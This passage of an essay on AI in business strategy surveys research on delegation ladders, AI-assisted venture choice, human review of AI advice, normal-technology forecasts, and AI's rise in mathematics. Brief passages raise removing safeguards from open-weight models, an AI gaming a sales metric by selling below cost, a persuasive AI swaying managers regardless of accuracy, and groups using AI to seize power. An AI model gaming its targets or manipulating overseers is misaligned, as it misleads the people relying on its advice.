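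An example of level 3 is Apple, which had succeeded in designing its own phone chips and reasoned that the same approach would work for laptops. An example of level 4 is Sam Walton, who built Walmart around a new geographic arrangement of stores that solved a supply problem. According to the essay, human judgement is particularly critical at level 4 because nobody has data on a business like that until someone pays to launch it.

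The table describes how people and AI currently divide the work, and the evidence for it is uneven. AI's strength at level 1 is well supported. Besides the forecasting contests, the essay cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which machine-learning models predicted the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than human decision-makers did. AI's limit at level 4 is less well supported. In the same issue, *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) argues, much as Felin does, that language models can't make scientific or strategic breakthroughs because they favour whatever is most common in their training text. AI's recent proofs contradict the claim about science, and the claim about strategy rests on the same argument. It would be safer for the field to plan around measured failures.

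### What an assistant did for 348 decision-makers

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps people tell which of two ventures will succeed. All participants had held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter products, listed the pros and cons of each, and picked the likelier success. One product, a bottle with a water filter, had raised its money, shipped on time and reached ordinary shops. The other, a charging and storage device for power sockets, had done none of these. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot built on GPT-4o and randomly limited some to three minutes per venture.

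| | No limit, no AI | No limit, AI | Three minutes, no AI | Three minutes, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (categories covered) | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Depth (points per category) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Picked the right venture | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

The categories included market size, costs and funding. With no time limit, AI more than doubled the breadth of people's lists and cut their depth by a third. It didn't significantly improve people's foresight in either condition. People with the chatbot also reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists, and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves.

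"Depth" here is an average. The AI users wrote more in total, but in less depth on average. When there was no time limit, multiplying breadth by depth gives roughly 10 points per person without AI and 15 with it.

The result on foresight is also weaker than it sounds. With no time limit, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 18 better. Combining the timed and untimed groups, 65% of AI users picked the right venture, compared with 58% of those without AI, but the difference is still not statistically significant. Everyone judged the same two ventures, so a different pair might have given a different result. The chatbot was a November 2024 model with instructions to use only information from the videos. Kanis and colleagues call the study a cautionary case, not a verdict against using AI.

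Csaszar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model, ranked 79% of venture pairs correctly without human help. A field preparing for a plateau could start by testing how often managers choose correctly when they consult a model that accurate. If the managers were still right only two times in three, they would be failing to use good advice.

### Framing, checking and disagreeing

Felin, who thinks AI can't do strategy at all, would presumably expect an AI assistant to be of little help. Other contributors to the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published have more to offer someone who will work with an assistant for years.

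Mari Sako compares strategists with doctors and lawyers, who diagnose a problem, draw inferences about it and then treat it. In a merger, diagnosis means collecting financial information about the target, inference means applying finance theory to it, and treatment means agreeing a deal and carrying it out. She expects AI to do much of the first two, but thinks treatment will be the hardest to automate because it depends on judgement about a particular case. She borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between easy-to-learn tasks, where actions have a simple link to a measurable outcome, and hard-to-learn ones. An exam question is easy to learn in this sense, even if few people can answer it, because someone has already framed the problem. AI's mathematical proofs largely answer questions of this kind, so they are only weak evidence against her view.

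Jessica Hullman is more concerned about checking. She says that AI's consistency and robustness have not kept pace with its capabilities. Models that are good at finding one detail in a long document, she says, can be surprisingly bad at noticing that something is missing. For example, an AI's report on an acquisition might read well but not mention the target's pension debts. Hullman wants people to stay involved enough to understand the assumptions at each step. That will be harder if, as Kanis and colleagues found, people who use AI remember less of their own analysis.

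Checking can also do harm. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right a fraction *a* of the time. A human reviewer catches a fraction *d* of its mistakes and wrongly overturns a fraction *f* of its correct advice. After the review, the share of right decisions is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*,

so the reviewer helps only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its mistakes and overturns 5% of its good advice raises the share of right decisions to 86%. A reviewer who catches just as many mistakes but overturns 15% of the good advice lowers it to 78%. Companies that keep a "human in the loop" rarely know which kind they have. Researchers could find out by planting errors in some AI-written analyses and leaving others alone.

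James Evans thinks the form of AI advice matters as much as its quality. People tend to adopt a single credible recommendation from an AI without much thought, which is known as automation bias. In his team's experiments, people who did this felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. They did better when the AI openly argued for or against their initial view, although their confidence fell. When two AIs argued on either side of their view, they did better and also felt better calibrated. A board could copy this by having one AI argue for a merger and another against it before anyone sees a recommendation. However, the experiments tested whether people could spot false information, which is very different from deciding on a merger.

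Kanis and colleagues found that AI made people's lists less alike. This may offer Evans less encouragement than it seems to, because most of the apparent disagreement may just reflect the length of the lists. Their measure adds up how far each list is from the average one, and long lists tend to be further away. Breadth and agreement had a correlation of −0.80.

### Trials that stay valid

Karim Lakhani wants the field to run something like clinical trials of AI inside companies. In one at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within the model's abilities and 20% worse on tasks outside them. He calls the boundary between the two a "jagged technological frontier". By 2026 it has moved so far that a 2023 list of the tasks on each side is mostly of historical interest. In a plateau the boundary would stop moving, and a good map of it could be useful for a decade.

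Measuring where AI helps, and by how much, takes time. If AI raises the chance of picking the right venture from 62% to 66%, researchers would need about 4,500 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kanis and colleagues tested 172 people without a time limit. Researchers would also need many more pairs of ventures. Few people would pay for a study that size while AI is improving quickly. Even the small experiment was published more than 14 months after the release of the model it tested.

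Lakhani also proposes tournaments modelled on Robert Axelrod's, in which people submitted strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Teams of people, people with AI, and eventually AI on its own would work on the same difficult strategic problems. This would test the division of labour directly. If people with AI beat AI alone at levels 3 and 4 of the causal ladder but not at levels 1 and 2, companies would know where to put their best people.

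Teaching would change less than research. A graduate who has never valued a company without AI will struggle to notice when an AI has done it badly, so business schools would still need to teach accounting, causal inference and how to write a business case. A course could have students do an analysis by hand, repeat it with AI, and then look for planted errors in an AI-written one. Schools could grade them on both *d* and *f*, since a student who distrusts everything will catch every mistake but also reject sound work.

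Some evidence counts against this plan. In Kanis and colleagues' sample, people who had taken a strategy course were no better at picking the right venture (a correlation of 0.02), and their lists were no broader. An earlier study by Heshmati and Csaszar found that a course improved both. Results from one pair of ventures can't overturn that finding, but schools that say they teach judgement should measure whether they do.

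### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the fullest case for expecting slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, use the title to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

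They distinguish three stages. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, illustrates them with law firms. Training a better language model is invention. Using it to build a legal research tool is innovation. Persuading law firms to adopt the tool throughout their work is diffusion, which depends on habits, contracts and liability, and can take decades however good the model is.

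This forecast is of slow uptake, not a plateau in ability. Slow uptake would give a business school time to adjust its teaching and debate the law on directors' duties, but its studies of particular models would still go out of date, so slow trials are worthwhile only if the models themselves plateau.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified and extended the argument. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and explained why he isn't very worried about one candidate, recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. In August, they concluded from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. This is compatible with METR's suggestion that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, because an assistant can speed up research without being able to direct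 it. But a discontinuity from recursive self-improvement is no longer a remote possibility, and anyone planning around slow diffusion ought to watch for it more closely than anything else.

Critics think the framework is complacent. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and sees work on governance and alignment as extremely urgent. The suspicion may be right about readers, but it isn't evidence about AI. The rapid adoption of coding tools is a better objection. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers and found that most had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents.

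### The test case of programming

Programming is a demanding test of the framework because AI is unusually good at it and few regulations restrict its use. If use and output had risen together, that would count against the framework, but so far output has risen much less. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

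*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, centers on what appears to be the same study, covering 100,000 developers. The essay cites an eightfold rise in lines of code alongside the same 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap with a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI compresses the middle layer, writing the code, but people still have to decide what to build, test the result and take responsibility for it.

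If execution took a share *s* of the work before AI, and AI makes execution *k* times as fast and changes nothing else, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). With a *k* of 2.8, which matches the 180% rise in activity, a 30% rise in releases implies that execution took a little over a third of the work. With a *k* of 8, it took about a quarter. Both shares are plausible, since developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time on coding in the studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Even if AI wrote perfect code instantly, releases would rise by only 56% in the first case and 36% in the second.

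Counting releases may understate the gains. Code rose eightfold while releases rose 30%, so each release has about six times as much code, some of which could be useful features. The flat downloads suggest that users haven't found the extra code very valuable, but people may take time to discover better software.

The deeper disagreement is about whether the outer layers will stay human. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it to do so, and human effort moves to harder decisions. They see no limit to this process. Superhuman strategic ability would set one, because there would be no harder decisions that people could make better than AI. Their fallback is that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms, whatever AI can do. Both points are easy to defend if AI plateaus. The programming evidence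 is therefore a good guide to what a plateau would be like, but little help in predicting whether one is coming.

It also suggests which jobs would be at risk. In the first full year after New York added an AI checkbox to its mass-layoff notices, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, in a notice covering 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies fill in the form themselves, so this isn't strong evidence that AI is causing few layoffs. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment of software engineers is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If strategy follows the same pattern, companies will keep their senior strategists and hire fewer junior analysts, and the field will have to find another way to train the next generation.

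### AI safety if progress slows

If AI capability plateaued, safety researchers would have less reason to prepare for systems that outwit their overseers and more reason to study the ones already in use. In the abstract for a Stanford talk, posted in May on SUpost (2026), the speaker argued that if AI's effects unfold over decades, researchers are collecting too much evidence about capability. The speaker proposed "open-world" evaluations, which test AI on messy real tasks, and separate measurements of reliability.

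Reliability is separate from capability because two systems with the same score can fail in different ways. Suppose two AI systems each get 80% on a test. One always solves the same 80% of the tasks, so its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has an 80% chance on every task, so it would get the same task right five times in a row only about a third of the time, and nobody could predict which attempt would fail. Capability research tends to raise the scores of both kinds of system without showing buyers, such as hospitals, which kind they have.

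Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2024 that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad things. A plateau would strengthen their case. If the best models stopped improving, open-weight models would catch up within months, and anyone could remove their safeguards, as the Centre for Future Generations imagined in its "Decentralised mayhem" ending. Defenders would gain more by fixing vulnerable software and watching for fraud than by adding restrictions to a few companies' models.

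For systems already in use, Narayanan and Kapoor want better data on how often people let AI do high-stakes work without proper supervision. They call the lack of such data one of the most critical gaps in the evidence. They point to an early attempt to collect it in programming, SWE-chat, which logs how volunteers use coding agents. Only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in what developers saved to their projects. When developers let the agent work unsupervised, the saved code introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The volunteers may not be typical, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite no comparable data for hospitals, banks or law firms.

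Researchers would be unwise to drop their work on controlling superhuman systems altogether. OpenAI's pretraining stalled for almost three years and then improved sharply. If the safety field had disbanded its specialists during the stall, it would have had little time to find new ones.

### If the plateau does not come

By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that a class of technology that has never existed before could arrive within two years, and possibly sooner. If it does, a 4,500-person trial that started in 2027 and reported in 2029, however careful, would describe an assistant nobody used any more. The scholars who ran it would have learned little about the systems that had replaced it.

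The habit of checking would do more harm than the wasted research. A reviewer who catches half of an AI's mistakes and overturns 5% of its good advice adds six good decisions per hundred when the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI improves until it is right 97% of the time, the same reviewer lowers the share of right decisions to just under 94%. Business schools would have trained a generation of executives to review AI advice this way, and boards would regard it as prudent. O’Reilly observes that companies adopt new technology gradually and then suddenly, and that the late ones often regret it.

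Some of the work would keep its value. Lakhani's tournaments would show AI on its own starting to beat people who work with AI, which would be one of the most direct signs available. Tests with planted errors would give yearly estimates of *d* and *f*, and a school could decide now to stop teaching routine review of a type of decision once *af* exceeds (1 − *a*)*d*. That would work for pricing or sales forecasts, where results come in quickly enough to measure *a*. For mergers, it would take years to learn that *a* had risen, and boards would go on overruling good advice in the meantime.

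## Preparing for superhuman strategic ability: research and practice

If AI became better at strategy than the best human groups, boards would need to know which decisions to delegate and when. Strategy scholars have begun to work this out. Delegating the biggest decisions too soon could lose a board the company, but it would lose money if it kept overruling a better strategist. In 2026, AI overtook mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists at much of their work, so their response gives an early view of how a field reacts.

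### The delegation ladder

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to the *Strategy Science* special issue, pairs its causal ladder of strategic tasks with a delegation ladder, which ranks how much authority a company gives an AI. The four tiers follow a human career:

- **Tier 1, analyst:** the AI gathers and summarises information.
- **Tier 2, associate:** it proposes options for a problem that people have defined, and people choose.
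- **Tier 3, unit manager:** it makes recurring decisions itself, within fixed budgets and rules.
- **Tier 4, chief executive:** it proposes or makes major commitments, such as mergers.

The essay keeps the two ladders separate because a company may not care how an AI reaches its decisions if the results are good. Speech recognition, for example, improved as engineers relied less on linguists' theories and more on data. The essay therefore predicts that AI will take over first where results are easiest to measure, which may not be where the reasoning is simplest.

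Four conditions determine how much authority an AI can be given. People must be able to check its results credibly and repeatedly, limit or reverse its mistakes, say what a good result is, and hold someone accountable.

Suppose a British coffee chain is thinking about entering Poland. At Tier 1, its AI reports on rents, wages and competitors in Polish cities. If it gets a rent wrong, a manager can look up the correct figure. At Tier 2, it compares opening shops, franchising and buying a local chain, and lists the ways each could fail. At Tier 3, the board has approved £10 million for 20 trial shops, and the AI picks the sites, sets the prices and closes shops that keep losing money. At Tier 4, the AI decides whether to enter Poland and can commit £300 million.

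| Condition | Tier 3: running 20 trial shops | Tier 4: deciding to enter Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable results | Weekly sales from 20 shops | One result, after several years |
| Limited downside | At most £10 million | Up to £300 million, much of it in long leases |
| A goal people can state | Profit per shop within two years | Unclear: profit, growth or keeping a rival out |
| Accountability | A regional manager audits each choice | Directors answer for a decision they may not understand |

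The essay puts market entry at Tier 4. According to the essay, before promoting an AI to that tier, a company would need stress tests, clear rules on liability and a "scorecard" showing the board how much risk the AI tends to take.

The chain could also move part of the decision down a tier by entering one city at a time and letting the AI decide after each whether to continue. This would replace one large bet with several smaller ones, with results from each city available before the next decision. But a rival could notice the first shops and take the best sites everywhere else.

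According to the essay, competition in financial trading quickly pushed firms to hand decisions to machines once the machines had a record of better performance on an agreed measure. Trading meets the four conditions unusually well, so delegation in strategy should be slower. It might still happen too quickly, because companies could copy an AI-run competitor after a single lucky success.

### Making strategy verifiable

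Felipe Csaszar, who expects AI to learn strategy once people can verify the results, wants the field to work on the first condition. In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, he proposes three kinds of measure:

- **Performance benchmarks** test predictions about events the AI hasn't seen, such as how a share price will react to a merger announcement or how a new product will sell.
- **Comparative evaluations** have experts rate AI-written and human-written plans for novelty, feasibility and expected value.
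- **Capability assessments** test what a board would want to know about any chief executive, including knowledge of the industry, appetite for risk and ability to reason about causes.

In a study summarised in the introductory essay, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight language models at finding analogies for business problems. People often missed useful analogies but rarely misapplied one. The models missed few but suggested many that didn't fit. For now, a company could have AI propose analogies and people screen them. If later models stopped making bad suggestions, the screening would add little.

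Csaszar also makes five predictions for the field to test:

1. People with AI will beat people without it on strategic tasks with verifiable outcomes.
2. Companies that build their decision processes around AI will gain lasting advantages, even though everyone can buy the tools.
3. Organisations that use AI to look ahead will reallocate their resources better.
4. Several AIs that debate a plan will do better than one AI answering a single prompt.
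5. Large-scale search will find options that human teams overlook.

None of these directly tests whether an AI makes better or worse decisions when people work with it, which is what a board would most need to know in a superhuman future. Karim Lakhani's proposed tournaments would test this, because AI would compete both alone and alongside people.

Any such measure is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Among the coffee chain's existing shops, those with the highest first-year sales may usually be the most profitable, which makes first-year sales look like a useful early sign of a good site. But if the company rewards its AI for first-year sales, the AI can raise them by selling coffee below cost, and they will no longer be a good guide to profit.

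Csaszar's own measures have this weakness. A share price reaction reflects what investors think of a merger in the days after the announcement, so an AI trained on it would learn which mergers investors like. He also cites a study in which experienced investors rated AI-written business plans above those entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. An AI trained on those ratings would learn to impress investors, which only partly overlaps with learning to build a business. Researchers could reduce the problem by keeping some measures out of training and checking a sample of decisions against their outcomes years later.

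The introductory essay calls for journals and departments to count benchmarks and software as research, and for doctoral programmes to train scholars who can work with engineers. It warns that otherwise other disciplines will build strategy tools based on cruder ideas of good strategy. Csaszar gives the example of statistics, which largely left machine learning to computer scientists.

Neither mentions that if AI is weak at strategy because it has no good signal to learn from, scholars who supply that signal will help to bring about the future they are preparing for. Boards need these tests to know when delegation is safe, so this isn't a decisive objection to them, but it is a good reason to publish a benchmark's results and withhold the questions and answers that developers could train on.

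### Whether managers would follow an AI strategist

A strategist's ability helps a company only if people act on it. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models an organisation in which a strategist, human or AI, either controls a decision or can only advise the manager who makes it. Let *s* be the chance that the strategist is right, *m* the chance that the manager is right, and *r* the chance that the manager follows the strategist's advice. With control, the decision is right with probability *s*. With advice alone, it is right with probability

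*rs* + (1 − *r*)*m*.

Control therefore improves the odds by (1 − *r*)(*s* − *m*). Control makes no difference when managers always follow the advice, and it lowers the odds when the strategist is worse than the manager. Gans invented figures for two decisions, and the last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Strategist and decision | *r* | *s* | *m* | Right with control | Right with advice only |
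|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, supply chain | 85% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 88.5% |
| Human, supply chain | 70% | 75% | 80% | 75% | 76.5% |
| AI, entering a new market | 40% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| Human, entering a new market | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 76% |

Gans concludes that an AI needs formal authority least where it is strongest. Supply chains produce plenty of data, so the AI can show managers why it is right, and they mostly do what it recommends. He also counts the benefit of consistent decisions across a company. Managers ignore the human strategist on supply chains twice as often as they ignore the AI, so if consistency matters enough, the human needs authority there more than the AI does.

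Gans calls his picture of AI a caricature, and he assumes that AI would be worse than people at judging new markets. A superhuman strategist would be better than people at this. Suppose it was right about new markets 90% of the time, but managers still followed its advice only 40% of the time. The company's decisions would be right 90% of the time if the strategist made them, but only 72% of the time if it advised, which is worse than the 76% with a human adviser.

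This conflicts with the delegation ladder. Authority would help the AI most in decisions like market entry, where managers don't trust it, but a board also has the least evidence there that the AI deserves authority. In supply chains, managers who take 85% of an AI's advice have nearly delegated the decision already, even if they are still formally responsible for it. Companies can measure *r* from their own records and may find they have delegated more than the board realises.

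They could also try to raise *r*. Gans notes that an AI could explain its reasoning to every regional manager at the same time, which no chief executive can do. But a persuasive AI raises *r* whether or not it is right, and if *s* is lower than *m*, the company's decisions get worse with every manager it persuades.

### If every company delegates

Gans mostly studies a single organisation. Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, ask what would happen if every company in a market let its own AI choose its business model. Each AI in their model forecasts what every option in a catalogue, perhaps trillions of them, would earn. It picks the option with the best forecast, observes the result and updates its forecasts, but it never observes what the other options would have earned.

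They prove that such a market settles into a "self-confirming equilibrium", in which every AI makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts predict the results of that choice almost perfectly. But forecasts about options that no AI tries can stay wrong forever. The companies may still launch new products, but they stop adopting new business models long before they run out of options to try.

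In one example, two companies each choose how much to produce. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total output.

| Own output | Rival's output | Price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 1,125 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 |

At the start, each AI estimates that it would earn 837 by producing 22.5 and 778 by producing 30, so it produces 22.5. It earns more than it estimated, so it never tries 30 and never learns that producing 30 would have earned 1,125 against its current rival. Customers pay 55 instead of 40, although nobody has agreed to fix prices.

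A capable AI might avoid this particular trap. The AIs in the example keep a separate set of forecasts for each option, so they learn nothing about the others from trying one. An AI that knew the formula for the price could calculate the 1,125 without trying it. Lock-in is more plausible when nobody has a formula, for example when a bank tries to predict what would happen if it abolished all its fees.

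In the model, a manager can break the lock-in by adding a business model that wasn't in the AI's catalogue. Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can sense when the catalogue is missing something and that current kinds of AI can't. They say colleagues resist this assumption more than any other, and leave open whether it will continue to hold. An AI that was better at strategy than the best human groups would presumably have this ability too. The model therefore better fits an intermediate future in which boards delegate to AI that optimises very well but doesn't question the options it has.

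Managers may also prefer not to interfere. In the model, a manager looks for a new, cheaper business model only if

*ηδᵈ*(2*ω* − 1)*s*/(1 − *δ*) > *K* + *φ* + *η*(1 − *δᵈ*)*V*.

Here *η* is the chance that the search succeeds, *δ* is what a pound next year is worth today, and *d* is the number of years the market takes to settle again. *ω* is the chance that it settles into comfortable profits instead of fierce competition, and *s* is now the yearly saving. *K* is the cost of the search, *φ* is the cost of rivals' reactions and of any initial poor performance, and *V* is the value of carrying on as before.

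The better the AI has done for a company, the less reason anyone there has to look for something new. Suppose *η* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.9, *d* is 2, *ω* is 0.8, the saving is £20 million a year, and *K* and *φ* total £10 million. The left side is then £48.6 million. For a company that earns £100 million a year, *V* is £1 billion and the right side is £105 million, so its manager leaves things alone. If the company earns £20 million a year instead, the right side is only £29 million and the manager goes ahead.

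That result depends heavily on the harsh assumption that the company earns nothing while the market resettles. If it lost only a tenth of its usual profit in those two years, the right side for the more profitable company would fall to £19.5 million, and its manager would go ahead too. Researchers could study how much companies lose when they change business models to find out how serious lock-in is likely to be.

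Neshenko and Ryall recommend that companies let AI update its choices often, but have managers hold occasional "frame audits" to consider whether the AI's options and goals are out of date. They suggest persistent forecasting errors as one reason to hold an audit. But a locked-in company's forecasts are accurate, so forecasting errors would never prompt one. Companies should therefore hold audits on a fixed schedule and record how often they try a business model for the first time.

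### A tool that everyone owns

If every company had a superhuman strategist, it isn't clear that any would benefit for long. Barney and colleagues argue that a tool everyone can buy is a cost of doing business, not a source of advantage. In the *Strategy Science* debate, Csaszar replies that the internet was also becoming widely available in 1995, but Amazon and Google still built lasting advantages because they understood its potential better than others.

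His comparison works for the next few years, while companies are still learning what to do with AI. It works less well for a superhuman future, because competing companies would all be able to buy the same foresight from the AI, whereas Amazon's competitors had to work out for themselves what to build on the internet. Companies would then have to get their advantages from things the AI couldn't supply, such as private data, customers' trust or the money to run longer searches.

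Neshenko and Ryall add that companies with identical AIs may still choose different strategies, because they often earn more by not imitating each other. Two coffee chains with the same AI might do best by entering different countries. Barney's premise could also fail, because a developer might keep its best strategic AI for itself or sell it to only a few customers, which would give whoever had it an enormous advantage.

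### How mathematics and theoretical computer science have responded

Csaszar recounts that in 1943 Alan Turing and Claude Shannon debated whether an artificial scientist or an artificial chief executive would be harder to build. The chief executive now looks harder, at least compared with an artificial mathematician.

AI's ability in mathematics changed in less than a year. In February 2026, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, compared AI to an early-career graduate student who was good at searching the literature and drafting papers. It quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no AI produce a genuinely new idea. The blog agreed but warned that this could change quickly. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with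 more than 20 mathematicians, conducted just after OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten major open problems. Many were still optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, after giving a model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Computer-checkable proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

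In November a number theorist at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, worked with Claude for about six weeks and proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code. A computer has checked all of it, but people don't yet understand it.

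Young mathematicians were already worried about AI. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) report on 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to DeepTech, more than three-quarters said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, and over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, mostly because they feared falling behind.

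DeepTech describes the 70% as less willing to stay, but the question asked about the probability of staying. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces the question. Someone may want an academic career as much as ever but not expect to get one. That reading fits another result, reported in *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026), that 76.3% expected more difficulty finding an academic post.

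The survey started as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and the mood may have worsened since. Romero sees the answers as a sign of a dying field, and his title warns of empty classrooms. If he is right, mathematics could run short of people who can understand AI's proofs when it needs them most.

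Some mathematicians have tried to help one another adapt. In May, Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, advised beginners to use AI to learn more mathematics, and to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with it. After the October release, *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) invited mathematicians to publicly answer questions about AI and their own place in the profession, because Hagen suspected people's circumstances affect their views.

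STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers each. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

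The conference still received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. A limit of five papers probably affects few researchers, since most never wrote that many for one conference. Publishing the names and requiring a video may do more, because authors who can't explain their own paper risk embarrassing themselves publicly.

A group of theory faculty has made a similar proposal for hiring, which Fortnow (2026) describes in *How Will We Judge?* Committees would consider any works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, so a long list of recent papers would no longer help a candidate get a job. They would also test how well the candidate understands the works they consider.

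### What carries over to strategy

OpenAI's model produced no publishable result for more than 90% of the problems it received. That hardly matters in mathematics, because people and proof checkers can discard the failures. Suppose an AI strategist also made 4,000 proposals, of which 372 were good. An expert panel that approved 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones would approve 335 good proposals and 726 bad ones. Fewer than a third of the approved proposals would be good, and a company couldn't carry out more than a thousand proposals, such as entering new markets, to find out which ones were.

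Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement. As Leech and colleagues point out, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Strategists similarly have to check that the goal they give an AI matches what the company wants, which is harder because directors often disagree about what that is.

Strategy journals should expect a flood of submissions like STOC's and will have less protection against it, because a referee can't run a program to check whether a plausible study of mergers is right. But STOC's rules and the hiring proposal would work just as well in strategy, since they don't depend on proofs and test whether people understand their work. A business school could change one of the facts in a paper and ask a job candidate to defend its conclusion, for example if a regulator had blocked half of the mergers in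 the sample.

The Riemann proof is harder to imitate in business strategy. Mathematicians can rely on the proof before they understand it because a computer has checked it. A board that doesn't understand an AI's merger plan has only the AI's past record as a reason to trust it, and that record will be short for large mergers.

Strategy students are also unlikely to get a clear signal like the October release. Without one, some may leave because of a rumour that AI has overtaken strategists, while others may spend years training for jobs that are disappearing. Business schools could help by publishing yearly comparisons of AI and experienced executives, including those in which AI does badly.

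### Problems that cannot wait for better AI

If much better AI is coming, it makes sense to leave some problems for it to solve. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine the extreme version of this idea, that only alignment needs work now. The argument is that if superintelligent AI has the wrong goals, nothing else will matter, and if it has the right ones, it can solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster.

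They argue that we can't leave a problem for future AI to solve if the problem will arrive first. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. More capable AI would come too late to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

Other problems can't wait because the best chance to solve them comes early. International rules can last for decades. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new agreements by around 2027. Institutions and people also take years to prepare. If people still make the big decisions after superintelligence arrives, they will rely partly on what they learned beforehand.

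Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country values a share *x* of the world's resources at √*x*, so that each additional gain matters less to it than the last. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, but a 20% chance of getting everything is worth only 0.2. Rivals could therefore all gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to offer the deal and may break an earlier promise to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging, so their argument supports negotiating early more strongly than it supports the claim that a deal would hold.

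People can also act now to make later AI more useful. Governments could remove rules that stop officials from using the best systems, and developers could decide whether an AI adviser should flatter politicians or challenge them. In strategic management, a better method for valuing merger targets can probably wait, but work on the law about who is liable when an AI chooses the merger needs to start now. That law will take years to write, and companies that have already delegated the choice will lobby against changes.

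MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this preparation to home insurance, saying that little would be lost on much of it if the intelligence explosion never happened. That is fair for training experts or drafting agreements, but less so for one of their more surprising suggestions, starting the explosion earlier so that its fastest phase is less extreme. If that went wrong, everyone else would lose years they needed to prepare. *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach and aims to gain a decade by agreement.

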